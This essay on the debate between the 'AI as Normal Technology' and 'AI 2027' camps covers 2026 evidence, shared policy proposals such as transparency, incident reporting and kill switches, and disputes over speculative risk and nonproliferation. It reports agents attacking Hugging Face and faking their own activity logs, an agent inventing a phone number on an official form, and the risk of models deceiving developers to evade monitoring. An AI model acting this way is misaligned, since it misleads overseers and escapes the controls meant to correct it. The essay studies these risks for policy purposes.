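Economic evidence from 2026 mostly fits the first expectation. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that American growth was average and unemployment below 5 percent three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Radiology is the standard example of people keeping their jobs as AI takes over tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than in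 2016.

The authors also wrote that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. That now looks wrong. In January 2026 an engineer at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had hundreds of AI agents build a web browser. They ran for a week without interruption and wrote more than a million lines of code, though the browser could display only simple websites.

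In May, Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. Narayanan, Kapoor, and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines. Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and it had not reported checking whether the agents copied an existing system. The five critics still counted the project as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks with little or no help. Neither camp thinks strong AGI has arrived, so the authors' joint prediction about autonomy was wrong, at least for those tasks.

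### Benchmarks

Third, the authors expected most existing benchmarks to "saturate" soon, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on them. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best people on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought this might extend even to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released four months later.

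People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The best AI scores come from the foundation's own reports, the latest of which is *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 percent |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 percent |
| September, standard software | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 percent |
| September, with features designed by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 percent |

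The last two rows show the same model on the same day. In the fourth row, the software connecting the model to the puzzles used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the score to compare with other models, and that is still short of a full score. By either measure, AI scores rose from almost zero to well over half in six months. The foundation has verified a score of 98 percent on the first version of the test.

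SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark on which *AI 2027* had been too optimistic, became unreliable for a different reason. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer could score no more than about 84 percent. Those tests would lower human scores too, so AI could still outscore human experts under the same rules, as the statement requires. But a high score might now mean that a model has memorized the answers.

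Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are supposed to represent. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI 2027 forecasters agree that the gap between scores and usefulness is important but think it is smaller. They regard RE-Bench and HCAST, which supplies many of the tasks behind METR's time horizons, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

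Carlini, who works at Anthropic, had Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, at a cost of about $20,000. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system and passed a large share of the standard tests, but users complained that without extra setup it failed on "hello world", the first program that beginners write. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that we should expect such gaps between test results and practical use, because a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on.

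Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent tests don't always confirm the scores developers report. Still, the third expectation looks likely to come true on time or early. That will do little to settle the debate, because both sides predicted it but disagree about what it means.

### A flight to Paris in 2029

The authors said none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They compared AI with a travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't send you to London by mistake. An AI might get lost on the website, fail to book anything, and then claim that it had. The AI 2027 authors think developers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

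In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to get a simple breathing-exercise app into Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with the reviewers. It submitted the app after 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

The agent made two notable errors. It forgot where to find login details the researchers had given it, so a person had to step in. It also made up a phone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for the real one, and nobody noticed until later. The job cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on making and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied.

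A trustworthy human assistant would hardly invent a phone number on an official form. The authors expected this mixture of skill and carelessness, and expected AI to be useful wherever a person can check its work. The computer-use scores discussed earlier with Narayanan's personal-assistant test are also consistent with that. But one successful run can't show how often the agent would succeed, and at the present rate, agents would improve a lot in three years.

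The authors also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030, only narrowly agreed. By April 2026, the forecasters had moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. If Kokotajlo's median moved by that much, it would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and he might no longer sign this part of the statement.

### New science

The authors wrote that in early 2029 AIs "will not be able to independently discover new science". Companies have since made several claims that test this expectation, and some have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

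The best-supported results are in mathematics. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another, unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A proof that passes this check is correct as written, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and that the result is new. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

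In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Claude may have contributed something, but it started from the group's unpublished work.

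To do science beyond mathematics, AI also has to cope with experiments that go wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent must work out how an unknown material conducts heat. The agent starts with one completed experiment, may design four more, and has a simulator to help interpret them. In some versions, the simulator leaves out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, without the agent being told. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable in those versions at their default settings. They could apparently detect when a tool was unreliable, though they had not chosen the research question themselves.

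Whether the expectation holds therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "independently", which the authors didn't define. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals and validate the results. If mathematics counts as science and a person may choose the problem, the expectation for 2029 already looks wrong. But none of these claims shows that AI can find its own question and establish the answer without human help, if that is what "independently" requires.

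### As important as the internet

The fifth expectation, that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, is the vaguest. The authors admitted that it was hard to make precise, and no event before 2030 is likely to prove it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor added that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones. They think people would still have a lot to do, such as controlling AI and deciding how to use it. The forecasters consider the internet only a minimum, since they expect AI to become more important than any earlier technology very quickly afterwards.

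### Whether a middle position makes sense

Because the two sides agree so much about the near future, readers have looked for a position between them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a good one. In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that each essay rests on its own account of how technology causes change, and that mixing the two risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They conclude that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale. They also suggest that their view may already be the moderate one, since they compare AI to electricity.

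The warning is fair for some combinations of views, such as believing both that AI will soon learn any job from a handful of examples and that it will need decades of practice in each industry. But the guide makes separate cases about the economy and safety, and Thompson accepts only the first. He agrees that AI has had ordinary effects on jobs and growth, but he thinks its dangers are abnormal because it develops abilities that even its developers didn't foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about the dangers, but they acknowledge that many readers share his mixed view, and they don't call it inconsistent.

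Toner and colleagues describe another coherent position, in which AI companies automate their own research but lack the data to make their systems good at other work. Takeoff would then begin roughly as the forecasters expect, but the rest of the economy would change more slowly, which might give governments time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar narrow acceleration.

Other writers think the two essays leave something out. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor but objects to the word "normal". He cites a day in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok answered most questions, even about the weather, with debunked claims about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. When Zuckerman learned to program more than 40 years ago, the programmer made the mistakes and the computer was strictly logical, but that is no longer true with AI.

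Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, but this only partly answers Zuckerman. Nobody foresaw what cars would do to cities, but a car still turned left when its driver turned the wheel left. Zuckerman is complaining that AI systems themselves behave unpredictably, which is closer to the forecasters' worry about alignment.

In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) starts from different premises and says he isn't reconciling the two views. He compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense more knowledge than any person could hold into something people can act on. A buyer can learn what she needs to know about supply from a price, without knowing anything about the mines or factories behind it. Farrell thinks language models do something similar for written culture. He wants to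 know how they will change relations between people, and he doubts that either computer scientists or today's social scientists are ready to say.

Farrell concedes that these questions look trivial to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, so his essay can't settle when or whether it will arrive. The essay fits better with the normal-technology view. It adds the political explanation that new technology spreads slowly partly because people fight over who will gain from the changes it requires.

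### The promised metrics

At the end of the joint statement, its authors said they were still working together on metrics to help show early which of the two futures is coming. No joint metrics seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

The nearest substitute is CRUX, the project behind the App Store experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan run it with researchers from universities, government, non-profits and industry. These researchers have a range of expectations about AI, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*. The group plans to test agents on a new long, messy task every month or two, including tasks in AI research. A person may help the agent past incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, because the aim is to find the most that AI can do. The tests should give early warning of new abilities, but they are less useful for deciding between the two views, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects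 even from very capable AI.

Toner and colleagues argue that better metrics might not settle the matter because the two sides interpret the same results differently. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a lack of general intelligence, while the other sees clumsy software that developers will soon fix. When AI automates more of a researcher's tasks, some see progress accelerating and others expect it to stall once AI has finished the easy tasks.

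The authors suggested watching how quickly AI advances through four levels of research work, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing experiments, and setting the direction of a whole programme. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They warned that there may be little evidence of progress on those levels until shortly before AI can do everything, so they proposed measuring how long AI takes to get from each of the lower levels to the next.

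## Policies that both sides support

The two sides can't yet tell which future is coming, but they agree on six policies for the meantime, which they set out in the second half of their joint statement in Asterisk. Alexander had already told readers of AI Futures Project that many of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations "mirror our own" and he considered the pair "maybe 75% allies".

### Why one policy can suit both views

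In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They call some of these "no regret" policies. Their examples include transparency rules, more technical expertise in government, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.

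Both sides can support a policy that is worth having whether AI progresses slowly or fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reporting rule has a net benefit of 2 units if progress is slow and 19 if it is fast, so it is worth having whatever the chance of fast progress. Another rule that gains 20 units if progress is fast but loses 5 if it is slow is worth having only if the chance of fast progress is above 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate that chance well enough to base policy on it, while the AI 2027 forecasters estimate it routinely. The two sides don't need to settle that disagreement to support the first rule.

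### Kokotajlo's agreement with Dean Ball

Kokotajlo had found common ground with an opponent before. In October 2024 he and Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, published TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed, and they still did. They proposed four measures for companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models:

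- A company tells the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, but not how it got there.
- It publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It publishes a "safety case", its explanation of why a model won't cause a catastrophe, with trade secrets removed.
- Its employees get legal protection if they report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the proposal, Ball said that technology takes so long to spread that he thought people exaggerated some of AI's dangers. He wanted AI companies largely to govern themselves for the next few years, while Kokotajlo wanted the government to take decisions about frontier AI away from them. But both feared that a few people would end up controlling very powerful AI, and both thought the public couldn't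 debate rules for systems it knew nothing about.

Kokotajlo expected safety cases to be short at first. For GPT-4, one paragraph saying that the model was too weak to take over the world would be enough. A much more capable model might need many pages, including experiments to check that it wasn't pretending to be aligned.

Ball relied on whistleblowers to enforce the plan without government audits. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, doubted that companies would always follow the plan in good faith and wanted compulsory testing by outsiders. The joint statement a year later called for independent audits. Ball later took a job at the White House, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

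### Treating every AI as possibly misaligned

Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. They want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also want more research, including on how to read a model's reasoning, examine its inner workings, and supervise AI whose work people can't fully check.

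Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on control, while the AI 2027 forecasters think control will fail without alignment once AI is superhuman. Both positions justify alignment research and outside safeguards today, though the two sides would probably divide a fixed budget differently.

The OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face fell well short of this advice.

### Keeping AI out of control of critical systems

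Both sides oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as datacentres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose it because they think people should limit AI's power instead of relying on its good behaviour. The AI 2027 forecasters fear that a misaligned AI would use such power to take over.

The AI 2027 team does, however, think it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or adequately controlled. They add that nobody is close to being able to provide such proof.

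The statement doesn't define autonomous control, and the lack of a definition matters most for technology companies. Anthropic describes its own work as people choosing the research directions and AI writing most of the code. People are still in charge in that arrangement. It is much less clear whether they would be if an AI also chose the experiments and a manager approved its choices without studying them.

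Lawmakers have mostly proposed ways to take back control from AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would help in an emergency, but as WLRN describes it, it wouldn't stop anyone from putting an AI in charge.

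### Transparency and outside scrutiny

Under the third shared policy, developers would have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors would evaluate models regularly during training and again at the end. Whistleblowers would get stronger protection, and independent researchers would get "safe harbours", which are usually promises that a company won't sue them or close their accounts for testing its models in good faith.

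Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want better evidence. They complain that researchers know very little about how criminals actually use AI, and that the main public database of AI incidents depends on what journalists choose to report. Kokotajlo wants society to learn what AI companies are building soon enough to react. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if governments required only one thing, it should be transparency, because it would help them write later, more important rules more competently.

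California adopted some of these policies in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed six weeks before the joint statement appeared. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

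It is hard to tell how well companies obey SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. At a hearing in August, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

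SB 53 doesn't require the independent audits that SB 1047 would have required. A newer California law, SB 813, sets up organisations to assess AI models from January, but the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the pledge, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026), the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".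 The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The usefulness of embedded evaluators will depend on what a company lets them examine. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited their investigation to an 18-day period ending on July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report still revealed a great deal about how the agents behaved, but the kind of auditor the joint statement describes would also have to be free to examine the company itself.

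Whistleblower protection also has gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's general whistleblower law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety testing, and covers only reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 adds protection for reporting serious dangers from frontier models, but it too is written for employees. Safe harbours for researchers seem to have made the least progress, since neither SB 53 nor the company pledges appear to include one.

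### Incident reporting in a slow world and a fast one

Incident reporting is a good test of whether one rule can serve both views. For example, a rule could require developers to report every case in which an AI agent entered a computer system without permission.

If AI progresses slowly, the reports build up over years. If, for example, 200 arrived in three years and 120 of them involved access keys that somebody forgot to delete, security staff would know what to fix first. Regulators could write rules for the tasks that cause trouble, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to labelling whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk. A low number of reports would also be useful, because it would suggest that people had exaggerated the danger.

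If AI progresses fast, the first few incident reports matter most. Three reports in one month, all involving unreleased models, might be the only sign outsiders get that a company's internal systems have begun to evade its monitoring. The government could then demand details or send evaluators before the company trained its next model.

The deadline would matter much more in the fast case. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would allow seven. The forecasters' takeoff forecast has AI speeding up research 5 times at its first milestone, then 25 and 250 times. At those speeds, a company would make this much research progress before it had to report:

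| Research speed-up | Progress in 15 days | Progress in 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 7 days |
| 5 times | 2.5 months | 5 weeks |
| 25 times | 1 year | 6 months |
| 250 times | 10 years | 5 years |

Both sides can support the rule and still want different deadlines. If AI progresses as quickly as AI 2027 forecasts, a whole generation of models could be released before a deadline that AI as Normal Technology would treat as ample.

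The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of the existing laws, which proved inadequate. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

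Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They were also unsure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. On August 10 an official from California's emergency office told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger, but it doesn't settle whether the incident met the condition about catastrophe.

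The conditions also work against the purpose of reporting. An official usually can't tell whether an agent deceived its developer until somebody has investigated, but these laws require a company to report only if deception has occurred. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when no harm results. To keep this manageable, they would allow more time for less urgent cases and let companies combine reports or submit them anonymously. They would also let agencies demand details, since the present laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

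OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and so faced questions that a more secretive company would have avoided. It has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The public may learn little even when a company reports an incident, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report might describe a security hole that nobody has fixed yet. But Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence that researchers can study, and researchers can't study reports that stay inside the state's Office of Emergency Services.

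### Expertise in government

Both sides want governments to hire people who can follow AI's progress and spread, and to test models that bear on national security. They also want governments to coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves. For example, if a new model were good at finding flaws in hospital software, somebody would have to warn the hospitals and the software's makers. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on such defences. The forecasters think officials might have only months to understand what a company had built, so they would need the expertise beforehand.

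Europe has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. Arnold and Llerena point out that the act also lets Europe share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement to protect it. They consider the UK AI Security Institute another source of expertise for American officials.

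The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. For now, much of the information from AI companies goes to state agencies, which often lack the staff and expertise to judge threats to national security. Some state laws also restrict what agencies may pass on about companies' internal use of AI.

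### Welcoming AI into the economy

Both sides agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, though they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". They expect AI's spread to bring immediate benefits, better defences against AI-enabled attacks, and more knowledge of what AI does well and badly.

This policy best fits the normal-technology view, in which slow diffusion is a drawback as well as a source of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good regulation can speed adoption. For example, a US law passed in 2000 gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped people trust online business, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in their use. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in what AI makes more valuable, such as training and open public data. They also warn against careless adoption, citing a New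 York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

The forecasters have a different reason to welcome widely available AI. Kokotajlo told Ball that within a few years the best agents might be "locked up" inside a complex of government, companies and the military, where ordinary people couldn't use them. Wider use of advanced AI also lets people outside the companies see its flaws sooner. But ordinary diffusion gives them only the models that companies choose to sell, so it doesn't solve the problem Kokotajlo described.

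Businesses are adopting AI largely independently of this agreement, and faster than governments are providing the support Narayanan and Kapoor want. A bipartisan package in Congress covers teacher training, workforce programmes and AI safety, but none of its bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

### Secret self-improvement

Finally, both sides think governments should watch for a rapid, secret gain in AI capabilities through recursive self-improvement. They disagree about how far self-improvement could go, but they agree that such a gain would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic.

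Both sides want information about capabilities, the rules companies give their models, safety techniques, incidents and test results to reach the public quickly. Three of Kokotajlo and Ball's four measures would supply much of it. The forecasters think secrecy could leave the public and most of the government unaware of a takeoff until it was nearly over. Narayanan and Kapoor can support openness without expecting a takeoff, because secrecy also hinders ordinary oversight. If self-improvement stalls, published results would show where and why.

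The statement is vague about what should happen if a government finds a secret takeoff under way. It mentions oversight and coordination but proposes no particular power to intervene.

This is also where current law is weakest. SB 53 requires large developers to periodically send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are also exempt from public records law. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring a company to report its risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives it a reason to assess less.

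Bills in Congress would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make companies report evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI. In the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors, was rewriting the bill to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The other, Republican Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes.

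## Where their policies part: uncertain risks, resilience and a negotiated slowdown

The two sides find it much harder to agree on restricting who may build powerful AI, a policy that might help in one of the two futures and do harm in the other. They disagree partly about how to treat a danger whose probability is in dispute.

### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Its path was already determined, and better measurements settled whether it would hit. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects uncertainty about how the future will unfold, which more observations are unlikely to resolve.

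They also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no good foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from a "reference class" of similar past events, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a good hand from an exact model of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

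Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the usual way of turning such estimates into policy, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. On that reasoning, a 10 percent chance of losing something worth U is as bad as the certain loss of 0.1 × U. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing rule costs society 2 units and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units:

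| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Expected loss the rule avoids | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 | 48 |
| 1 percent | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.4 percent, and forecasters whose estimates differ a hundredfold can easily disagree about whether it is. The rule's effect is also uncertain. If it made catastrophe a tenth more likely, perhaps because everyone came to depend on one licensed model, it would do harm at every probability in the table. Someone who counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent might put the loss at a billion units, and the rule would then be worth having even if the chance were one in a hundred million.

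Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Alexander asks whether their own wish to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would meet that standard.

### Nuclear war, COVID and distant dangers

In his reply for AI Futures Project, Alexander said the distinction between speculative and other risks was incoherent and would be a bad guide to policy even if it weren't. He pointed out that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. A quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 40 percent or more. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. He added that a god with complete foreknowledge would put the risk of nuclear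 war at either 0 or 100 percent, and would do the same for AI catastrophe.

Nuclear war does have a crude reference class. One nuclear conflict in 80 years is a rate of 1.25 percent a year, or about 27 percent over 25 years, which is within the Metaculus range. But Alexander thinks no reasonable forecaster would rely on that figure alone, since it would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced an attack on live television. The one conflict also took place in 1945, when only one country had the bomb. Alexander accepts that AI is the harder case but thinks the difference is one of degree.

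I think Narayanan and Kapoor have confused whether a risk is speculative with whether its probability is well founded. The asteroid was a speculative risk, but astronomers could calculate a well-founded probability from their measurements. Nuclear war isn't speculative, since hardly anyone thinks the risk could be zero, but its probability is poorly founded. So a speculative risk can still have a useful probability. The category itself survives Alexander's objection, because it depends on what research can find out, not on what a god would know. Researchers can study now whether AI systems acquire goals of their own, but they can't study what a president will decide in 2045. Still, a government can't judge how much to worry about a risk from whether it is speculative.

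Alexander uses COVID as an example of how to act while the research is unfinished. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" reasoned that the world usually doesn't change very fast, so they thought very bad scenarios were unlikely even if they couldn't say exactly why. Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor to the base-raters. He accepts that other scares came to nothing, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, but objects to the idea that people who are uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety.

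In both the asteroid and the COVID cases, more observation would resolve the uncertainty. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, but if cases of a disease double every five days, waiting a month for certainty means 64 times as many cases. Whether it is safe to wait for evidence about misalignment therefore depends on how fast AI improves. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform the world, there is time to learn, but if takeoff lasts a year, the decisive evidence may come too late to use.

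Alexander also argued that people should prepare for dangers that are decades away. Since Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates, he guessed from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they might expect such dangers in 50 to 100 years. He listed problems that earlier generations could have eased by acting sooner, including climate change, government debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing. These are good examples of neglect, but people understood fairly early what would have helped, so the list doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's point that some later technologies are impossible to foresee. It does support starting now on work that takes a long time, such as alignment research.

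Alexander read the essay as advising policymakers to neglect speculative risks, though he noted that it doesn't explicitly recommend this. Narayanan and Kapoor actually want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty. But they make an exception to their preference for "no regret" policies by recommending that policymakers cautiously promote competition and open models, whose weights anyone can download. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They reject explicit probabilities, but they seem to rely on an implicit one here, because the recommendation makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely or far enough away for policymakers to change course.

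### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main strategy against catastrophic risks. They take the term from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which includes export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open models. For example, if thieves stole the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, a defence that relied on governments keeping the model secret would fail. But the thieves would have much less to attack if hospitals and power companies had already used similar models to find and repair their own weak points.

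"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation concentrates power. With fewer companies building models, more products depend on each model, and a single flaw can affect all of them, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. And as training gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor more people to enforce the same limits.

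In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that nonproliferation would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI and think that restricting access can gain a few months at most, though they accept that this time might help defenders. To gain much more, governments would have to license models and control what researchers may publish, and might repeat the process for every later technology with dangerous uses. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

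Alexander had answered the 2025 version of this argument. He denied that his side wanted to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and said that most attempts to regulate AI safety had included exemptions for open-source projects. He expects companies' models to become dangerous long before open ones do, so he would limit what companies can do or have the United States and China agree to slow down. Such measures would reduce the risk of misaligned AI, keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, and even help open models compete.

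He also doubted that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to shocks. He asked whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on foreign terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This objection is fair if resilience means a government acting quickly, but it is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that many independent defences are less likely to all fail than a single defence is. Another of his examples, a joint US-Chinese agreement to deny chips to rogue states, clearly fits their definition of nonproliferation, so the two sides disagree about more than open models.

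### How Plan A would work

The forecasters set out a full alternative in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which most people call Plan A. It came out on July 9, 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Like *AI 2027*, it is a year-by-year scenario, but it describes what its authors think governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to AI Futures Project's announcement.

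Alexander contributed some of the writing but isn't listed as an author. His own account, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), supplies most of these steps:

1. **Pause.** Both countries declare their computing power, and the world temporarily stops training new models while negotiators work out the details, according to *Executive summary*, a reader's guide to the plan.
2. **Control new chips.** Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments tell them to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to check.
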